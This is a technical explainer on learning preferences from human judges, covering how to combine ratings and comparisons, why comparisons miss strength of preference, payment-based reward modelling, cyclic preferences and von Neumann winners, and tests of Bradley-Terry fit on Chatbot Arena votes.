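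Goldberger and Rudi report that they made this mistake themselves. They first corrected it by measuring each score relative to the average of all the scores. In the final version, the cutoff moves with the scores, and the scores of applicants near the cutoff have the most influence. If every score rises by 2 points, the cutoff does too, so their method gives no credit for learning about such a shift. This is right when the number of places is fixed, but an employer who might hire nobody would need to know how high the scores are overall.

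### Results against other methods

Goldberger and Rudi simulated choosing up to a tenth of the applicants from pools of 10 to 160. The budget was four units per applicant. A rating used one unit and was right 75% of the time, while a comparison used two or three units and was right 85% of the time. The table compares the final loss of several alternatives with that of the full procedure, over 24 combinations of pool size, number of places and units per comparison.

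| Alternative | Loss compared with the full procedure |
|---|---|
| Ratings only | 1.34 to 15.9 times as high |
| Ratings for half the budget, then comparisons | Higher in 22 of 24 cases, by up to 29% |
| Knowledge gradient, using the main rule only when stuck | Higher in 23 of 24 cases, by up to 281% |
| RateRank, an earlier method for mixing formats (up to 40 applicants) | 1.7 to 12 times as high |

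Comparisons alone did about as well as the full procedure when each comparison had a cost of 2. When that cost rose to 3, loss increased by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone, but by only 43% to 88% with the full procedure, because it could replace some comparisons with ratings.

The fixed half-and-half schedule came closer to the full procedure than the table may suggest, and in some cases did about as well. Only the choice between ratings and comparisons was fixed in advance, and the procedure still chose which applicants to ask about. Much of the benefit therefore comes from asking about the right applicants.

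The procedure also works best when it updates after each answer. The loss was 31% to 145% higher when evaluators answered in four large batches, but only 5% to 8% higher with 32 smaller batches.

### From simulated judges to real ones

In both papers, the evidence that mixing ratings and comparisons helps comes from simulated judges, whose answers in both formats depend on one hidden score. Real judges' ratings sometimes contradict their comparisons, and if that happens more often than random error would explain, no single score fits both formats. Fageot and colleagues tested SCoRa with the wrong kind of random error, and Goldberger and Rudi tested wrong accuracies and thresholds, but neither group tested this case. However, Goldberger and Rudi cite earlier work in which one score fitted people's ratings and comparisons well, as long as the formats could differ in accuracy.

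*Fusing Reward and Dueling Feedback in Stochastic Bandits* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) makes a weaker assumption: the formats must agree on which of two options is better, but the gap in ratings doesn't have to predict how often the better one wins. In each round, the learner receives a reward for one option and a comparison of two others. The paper proves that the learner can rule out each inferior option with whichever format leads to less regret, meaning the loss from choosing worse options. Suppose regret from the two formats counts equally. If b's average reward is only 0.1 below the best option's, but b loses to it 80% of the time, comparisons rule b out with less regret. If d's average reward is 0.4 lower and d loses 70% of the time, rewards do. One of the paper's algorithms keeps a shared list of candidates and removes an option as soon as either format shows it to be worse.

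Researchers have also combined ratings and comparisons from human judges. In *Towards Standardized Light Field Quality Assessment*, Mahmoudpour, Farias and colleagues (2026) scored the quality of light fields, which are images that let the viewer shift viewpoint. Light fields take so long to view that comparing every pair is impractical. Observers first rated each image on a coarse scale against an undistorted original, then compared only images in the same rating category. With 40 images divided evenly among five categories, this would reduce the number of pairs from 780 to 140. The drawback is that only the ratings separate images in neighbouring categories.

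Zhao and colleagues combined painting experts' comparisons and ratings into one score. They used paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on as anchors to place the ordered paintings on the 1-to-5 scale. Two methods of fitting the scores then differed by an average of 0.16 points, compared with 0.28 without the anchors. The combined scores therefore depend little on the fitting method, but this result doesn't show that collecting both formats is a better use of the experts' time than collecting one.

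A sensible starting point for finding the best few of many options is to rate them all roughly, then spend about half the budget comparing the leaders. Comparisons alone may do as well if each one costs no more than about twice as much as a rating. The small pilot that Shah and colleagues recommend can also show what each format costs and, if the same judges use both, whether the resulting rankings match.

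The adaptive procedure also needs estimates of how often ratings are right, how often comparisons are right, and what share of options gets a thumbs-up. The same pilot can provide all three. In Goldberger and Rudi's tests, overestimating the judges' accuracy did no harm, but underestimating it raised the loss by 41% with 80 applicants and 74% with 160. The program underestimated how many thumbs-up good applicants would get, so it placed too much confidence in the first few who did well and began comparing them before it had rated enough of the others.

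## What comparisons leave out

Well-chosen pairs and reliable judges make comparisons more informative, but collecting more comparisons cannot settle every question about the best policy. Comparisons may not show how much better one option is than another, or whether a gain on one task is worth a loss on another. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, there may be no best option.

### Half a cup for certain, or a gamble

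Suppose the coffee robot's trip can end with a full cup (x), half a cup (y) or an empty cup (z), and two owners both rank these x ≻ y ≻ z. A careful policy always delivers half a cup. A fast policy delivers a full cup half the time and an empty one half the time. One owner finds half a cup nearly as good as a full one, while the other finds it barely better than nothing.

| | u(x) | u(y) | u(z) | Average, careful policy | Average, fast policy |
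|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First owner | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second owner | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The careful policy is right for the first owner and the fast one for the second. But both owners give the same answer whenever the robot asks which of two outcomes is better, so the robot can't tell which kind of owner it has. Their answers only rank the outcomes (ordinal information), but averaging over chance outcomes requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another (cardinal information).

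Wang, Liu and Jin use an example of this form to prove that if judges never make mistakes, the best policy can be impossible to determine, even for a learner that knows exactly how its environment works. For a judge who never errs, the link function jumps from 0 to 1 where the two options are equal and is flat everywhere else, so a wide gap between the options produces the same answers as a narrow one. The guarantee for their preference-to-reward interface therefore requires a link function with a minimum slope.

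### How mistakes reveal strength

It follows, oddly, that a judge who sometimes errs can tell the robot more than a judge who never does. If the two owners' answers follow the Bradley–Terry formula, they choose the better outcome this often:

| | x over y | y over z | x over z |
|---|---|---|---|
| First owner | 52.5% | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Second owner | 71.1% | 52.5% | 73.1% |

The first owner often confuses a full cup with half a cup, and the second often confuses half a cup with an empty one. With enough repeated questions, the robot can tell the owners apart and choose the right policy for each. If the owners were far more reliable, so that every gap counted 100 times as much in the formula, the smaller gap would produce a mistake only about once in 22,000 comparisons, and the larger one practically never. The robot would then need a huge number of answers to tell the owners apart.

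Mistakes reveal strength only if the designer knows how their frequency depends on the gap. Wang, Liu and Jin give an example with three outcomes, where the best beats the middle one 70% of the time, the middle one beats the worst 80% of the time, and the best beats the worst 90.3% of the time. The Bradley–Terry curve fits these figures with gaps of 0.85 and 1.39. A link function made of straight lines fits them equally well with gaps of 0.2 and 0.3. The middle outcome lies 62% of the way from worst to best on the first scale and 60% on the second. A gamble with a 61% chance of the best outcome and a 39% chance of the worst is therefore slightly worse than the middle outcome on one scale and slightly better on the other. (The paper prints the two chances the wrong way round, but the proof works with them in this order.)

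These two curves lead to different choices only for gambles with a chance between 60% and 62%, so the difference would rarely matter. The uncertainty is much larger if the link function could be any increasing curve. The three percentages then show only that the middle outcome is more than halfway from the worst to the best, because it beats the worst more often than it loses to the best. Comparing more outcomes would narrow the range, since one curve has to fit every pair.

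To check whether the missing information about strength of preference matters, a designer can recompute the best policy under several sets of utilities, or several link functions, that fit the comparisons about equally well. If the same policy is best each time, knowing the order of the outcomes is enough. Otherwise, the simplest remedy is to ask about a gamble, such as "Would you rather have half a cup for certain, or an even chance of a full cup and an empty one?" This single question distinguishes the two owners, and the answer is still a comparison.

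### Trade-offs across prompts

Training that improves a chatbot's answers to some prompts can make its answers to others worse. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) tracked 100 validation examples while training a model with direct preference optimization (DPO). The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples ended with a higher loss than they started with. Any developer can detect this tradeoff by running the same check.

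Pairwise comparisons show which response is better but not by how much, so they give little guidance on which trade-offs to make. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, while model B has slightly better wording on two other prompts, worth 0.2 each. B wins on two of the three prompts, but A is far better overall.

Whitfill and Slocum turn this into an impossibility theorem. No algorithm that learns only which of two answers to a prompt is better can pick the most preferred available model for every possible preference and every set of available models. The proof needs only two models and two prompts:

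1. Model A gives the better answer to the first prompt, and model B gives the better answer to the second.
2. Two developers agree about both prompts, but one cares more about the first and so prefers A, while the other cares more about the second and prefers B.
3. Because they agree on each prompt, they produce identical comparisons.
4. An algorithm that receives identical data makes the same choice for both, so it is wrong for one of them.

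This is the problem of the two coffee drinkers again, with the random choice of prompt in place of the random spill.

The theorem assumes that each developer's preferences over whole models satisfy the axioms von Neumann and Morgenstern used to derive a utility function: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity means that for any x ≻ y ≻ z, some gamble between x and z is exactly as good as y. Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better. In *Lecture 8* of a course on learning from human feedback, Lambert argues that essentially none of these axioms hold for the preferences people give chatbot developers, because those preferences drift over time, depend on framing and can be intransitive. The impossibility result still holds, because if no algorithm can succeed for every preference that satisfies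 the axioms, none can succeed for a wider class that includes those preferences.

A more important assumption is that the comparisons contain no errors. If judges err as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, in the same way on every prompt, enough repeated comparisons would reveal how large each improvement is. Whitfill and Slocum reply that the frequency of errors measures how obvious an improvement is, which may have little to do with its importance. The strongest part of their case is an example with two improvements, correcting a glaring spelling mistake and replacing dangerous health advice with accurate advice. Nearly everyone will prefer the improved answer in both cases, so a Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally large.

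### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy is to ask judges how much they would pay, at most, to get the better answer instead of the worse one. They fit the reward model so that the gap between two answers' rewards matches the payment w, by reducing the average of

(r(x, better answer) − r(x, worse answer) − w)²

where x is the prompt. Adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt changes nothing, but the scale must be the same for every prompt. Comparisons made separately on each prompt leave that relative scale open. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with enough accurate payments, covering every prompt and every pair of answers, the method always finds the most preferred model. Unlike the impossibility result, this guarantee does depend on the four axioms.

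They collected more than 25,000 judgements from five people, using prompts from an Anthropic dataset and from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two unnamed chatbots. The judges reported that naming an amount made each label take roughly 6% to 10% longer. One of the highest values, 6.34 after rescaling, was for a full answer to a question about data structures over an error message. One of the lowest, 0.13, was for the slightly more informative of two good explanations of "nuclear family".

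A model trained on the payments predicted held-out payments with 56% less squared error than one trained only on which answer won. This shows that the amounts are more than noise. It is weaker evidence that they measure importance, because the model trained on payments was also tested on payments.

To train chatbots, Whitfill and Slocum changed DPO so that the gap between the implied rewards of two answers matches the payment. In the first row of the table, judges compared two whole models that differed on three prompts, and each method had to pick the model the judges preferred. The other rows come from training a 7-billion-parameter language model on the collected data.

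| Test | Trained on comparisons | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the preferred three-prompt model | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Favours the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, where the difference is in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, where the difference is in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

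The first result is the most convincing because it tests the question the theorem addresses and the difference is statistically significant. The two methods chose different models in 48 of 401 cases. In those cases, the payment-based method's choice was at least as good as the other 92% of the time, compared with 33% for ordinary DPO.

The middle rows match the theory's prediction. Payments didn't help the model get more pairs right, but they shifted its successes from style towards substance. But the differences are small, and both methods scored close to chance on the unweighted test. The results also varied greatly with β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. At one other setting, the unweighted scores were 50% for comparisons and 65% for payments. At another, both were 34%, which is below chance.

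In a further experiment, an existing reward model supplied the exact gap for each pair. The model trained on these gaps reached an average reward 50% higher than ordinary DPO, and it did better after 2,000 steps than ordinary DPO did after 14,000. Accurate gaps can therefore help a great deal, but it is still uncertain how accurately people can state them.

### Are payments the right measure?

The judges in the study offered only imaginary money, but Whitfill and Slocum cite a review of economic experiments to argue that hypothetical and real payments don't differ greatly. If judges exaggerated every amount by the same factor, the best model would stay the same. Uneven exaggeration could change which model comes out best, for example if judges overstated what they would pay by a larger factor for answers about health than for answers about cookery.

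The method also assumes that utility is linear in money, so that an improvement worth $5 is as good as five improvements worth $1 each. This is plausible for one person and small sums, but a dollar is worth less to a rich judge than to a poor one. To correct for this, Whitfill and Slocum divide each judge's payments by that judge's standard deviation. But if one judge received more important prompts than another, the correction also removes part of that real difference.

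It is also unclear whose preferences the payments reflect. The theorem is about one developer choosing a model, but the payments come from hired judges, who may not need the answer to a medical question themselves. On a small set of pairs labelled by several judges, the judges agreed with each other only about 67% of the time.

The theorem covers only comparisons of single answers, so other kinds of comparison can get round it, as payments can. The two developers in the proof would reply differently if asked whether they would rather have A's answers to both prompts or B's. Comparing complete chatbots is impractical, and Whitfill and Slocum estimate that one judgement might take weeks. But in their first experiment they obtained comparisons of models that differed on three prompts. A judge could also compare gambles, such as a 1% chance of correcting the medical error against better wording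 for certain. Whitfill and Slocum suggest these lottery choices for future work.

Many developers already have a rough measure of how strong a preference is but don't use it. Early work on Anthropic's Claude models, for example, used an eight-point scale with a strong preference for one answer at each end. According to Lambert, nearly everyone reduces such grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Keeping the grades takes no extra labeling, and in the HelpSteer2 experiments they improved the reward model when the training method used them well. But "much better" has no fixed size, so grades can't show how many slight improvements are worth one large one.

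### Preferences that run in a circle

If people prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, no set of scores can be consistent with all three preferences, even if the strength of each preference is measured exactly. This problem is more basic than cycles in a label ranker's predictions because the preferences themselves are circular, while some of the predicted cycles come from classifier errors.

Pooling the preferences of judges who are each consistent can create a cycle of preferences, and so can judging different pairs by different standards. For example, answer a might beat b on honesty, b might beat c on helpfulness, and c might beat a on following instructions. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds artificial test data by using different standards for different pairs.

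Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example in which each of the three preferences holds two thirds of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of the odds for each pair equals the gap between two scores, and gaps around a circle always cancel:

(r(a) − r(b)) + (r(b) − r(c)) + (r(c) − r(a)) = 0

In the example, the log-odds are ln 2 for each pair and add up to 3 ln 2, or about 2.08, so no scores fit exactly. The model fits best when it gives all three options the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

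*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that Bradley–Terry scores fit exactly if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of options. This is stricter than having no cycles. For instance, the four-option example of label ranking contains no cycle, but no Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce all six of its predictions.

The rule also provides a simple test of the Bradley–Terry model, which is to collect all three comparisons many times, with independent answers, and count how often they form a circle in each direction. Random answers will form some circles, and a judge who tosses a coin produces one in a quarter of all triples. But if the model is right, the two directions are equally common. In Dong and colleagues' example, the circle a ≻ b ≻ c ≻ a would appear in 8 of 27 triples on average, and the reverse in only 1 of 27.

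### The von Neumann winner

When no option beats all the others, a designer can look for the von Neumann winner, the policy with the best worst-case chance of winning:

π* = the policy π that maximizes the minimum, over all rival policies π′, of E[M[τ, τ′]]

Here τ is a trajectory from policy π, τ′ is one from policy π′, and M[τ, τ′] is the probability that a judge prefers τ to τ′. The policy may choose at random, and it wins at least half the time against any other policy.

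In the three-option cycle, suppose the policy picks a, b and c with probabilities p_a, p_b and p_c. Against a rival that always plays a, it wins with probability

p_a/2 + p_b/3 + 2p_c/3

This is at least one half only if p_c is at least p_b. The same condition requires p_a to be at least p_c against a rival that always plays b, and p_b to be at least p_a against a rival that always plays c. All three must therefore be equal, so the von Neumann winner picks each option with probability 1/3.

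Unequal margins change the mixture. In the cycle from the section on label ranking, a beat b 60% of the time, b beat c 70% of the time and c beat a 65% of the time. The margins over one half are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.15. Each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so a gets 4/9, b gets 3/9 and c gets 2/9. The mixture gives a the highest probability, although weighted voting put b first.

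As *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) notes, an option that beats every other is the von Neumann winner. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) argues for the von Neumann winner over the option with the most pairwise wins, partly because of how they handle copies. If someone adds an exact copy of b to the three-option cycle, a has two wins and every other option has one. The von Neumann winner still picks a one third of the time, c one third, and b or its copy one third. This is useful for chatbots, which often produce several nearly identical answers.

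The von Neumann winner doesn't account for strength of preference. If the coffee drinkers never make mistakes, the careful policy beats the fast one exactly when the fast one delivers an empty cup, which is half the time. The two policies therefore tie for both owners, although each owner has good reason to prefer one.

### What it costs to compute

For a short list of options with known probabilities, standard software can quickly find the von Neumann winner by solving a linear program. Collecting judgements of every pair takes the most work.

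It is harder when the options are policies that act over many steps. Wang, Liu and Jin let two copies of the agent play against each other. After each run, a judge compares the two final states, and the copy that reached the preferred one receives a reward of 1 while the other receives 0. Each copy learns with an algorithm designed for rewards that an opponent can change from run to run. With S states, A actions and H steps, the number of runs needed to come within ε of the von Neumann winner grows as

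S² · A · H³/ε²

ignoring constants and logarithms. The corresponding bound for ordinary rewards grows with S instead of S². The judge also has to make a comparison after every run, whereas the preference-to-reward interface needed a number of comparisons that didn't depend on the number of runs.

For problems with too many states to list, a similar bound on the number of runs grows as 1/ε⁷, where ε is the permitted error, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 128. These methods work only if the judge's preference depends on the final state alone, such as how clean a kitchen is at the end. For preferences about whole trajectories, Wang, Liu and Jin bound the number of runs but not the computing time.

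Language model developers can use an approximation that takes fewer resources. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the scalar reward with a preference model that evaluates two answers together and can represent cycles. The model represents each answer with several numbers, then combines both sets into a score whose sign reverses when the answers are swapped. With two numbers per answer, for example, three answers can lie at equal distances around a circle, each preferred to the next.

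### How often one score fails

The largest recent test found that a single score per option fits real votes imperfectly, but that cycles are not the main reason. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 language models to compare the result of each direct contest with the Bradley–Terry prediction. Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against shared opponents implied 60.3%.

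Related models generally showed this pattern. Votes between two versions of one model were as one-sided as the scores would predict if the score gap were 37% larger, which would raise a predicted win rate of 70% to 76%. The equivalent increase was 26% for different sizes of the same generation and 12% for other models from the same company. This is probably because similar models differ in only a few details, so the better one wins consistently, whereas a choice between very different models depends more on taste.

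The same gap in scores produces different win rates depending on how alike the options are, which matters to anyone who infers the strength of a preference from how often people make mistakes. But correcting for similarity hardly changed the order of the Arena leaderboard, and models that allow cycles predicted new votes almost no better than plain scores. Bakshi and colleagues caution that the Arena scores a chatbot over many prompts, so their result may not carry over to reward models, which score single answers.

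Individual experts can be very consistent. In *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), ten professional designers compared images from four generators in all six possible pairs. The released data contain 3,600 sets of comparisons, and none includes a cycle. The designers continued until their ranking was settled, which may have removed contradictions that a quicker procedure would have recorded.

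Dong and colleagues measured how much of a reward model's error on pooled human preferences comes from inconsistency that no score can remove. They used ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot conversations. This part of the error grew as the model distinguished more finely between options, because a coarser model can hide a cycle by treating two options as the same. They also report that the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. That probably reflects imperfect fitting, since a more detailed model could always match a coarser one by giving two options the same score.

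None of these studies gives a general rate of cycles in the data that developers use to train reward models, and most such datasets couldn't provide one. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, prove that their tests can detect a cycle only if the data include all three pairs of some inconsistent triple. If the comparisons contain no closed loops, some set of scores always fits perfectly. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in a single comparison, so there are no loops. To measure the rate, a developer has to spend part of the budget on complete triples and repeat them enough to separate real cycles from noise.

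A good fit doesn't prove that the scores measure what people would want after careful thought. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out that Bradley–Terry scores perfectly fit a habit of choosing concise answers or familiar formats. Comparisons alone can't distinguish such a habit from a considered preference, so the developer needs other evidence, such as a second judgement from people who have had time to check the answers.
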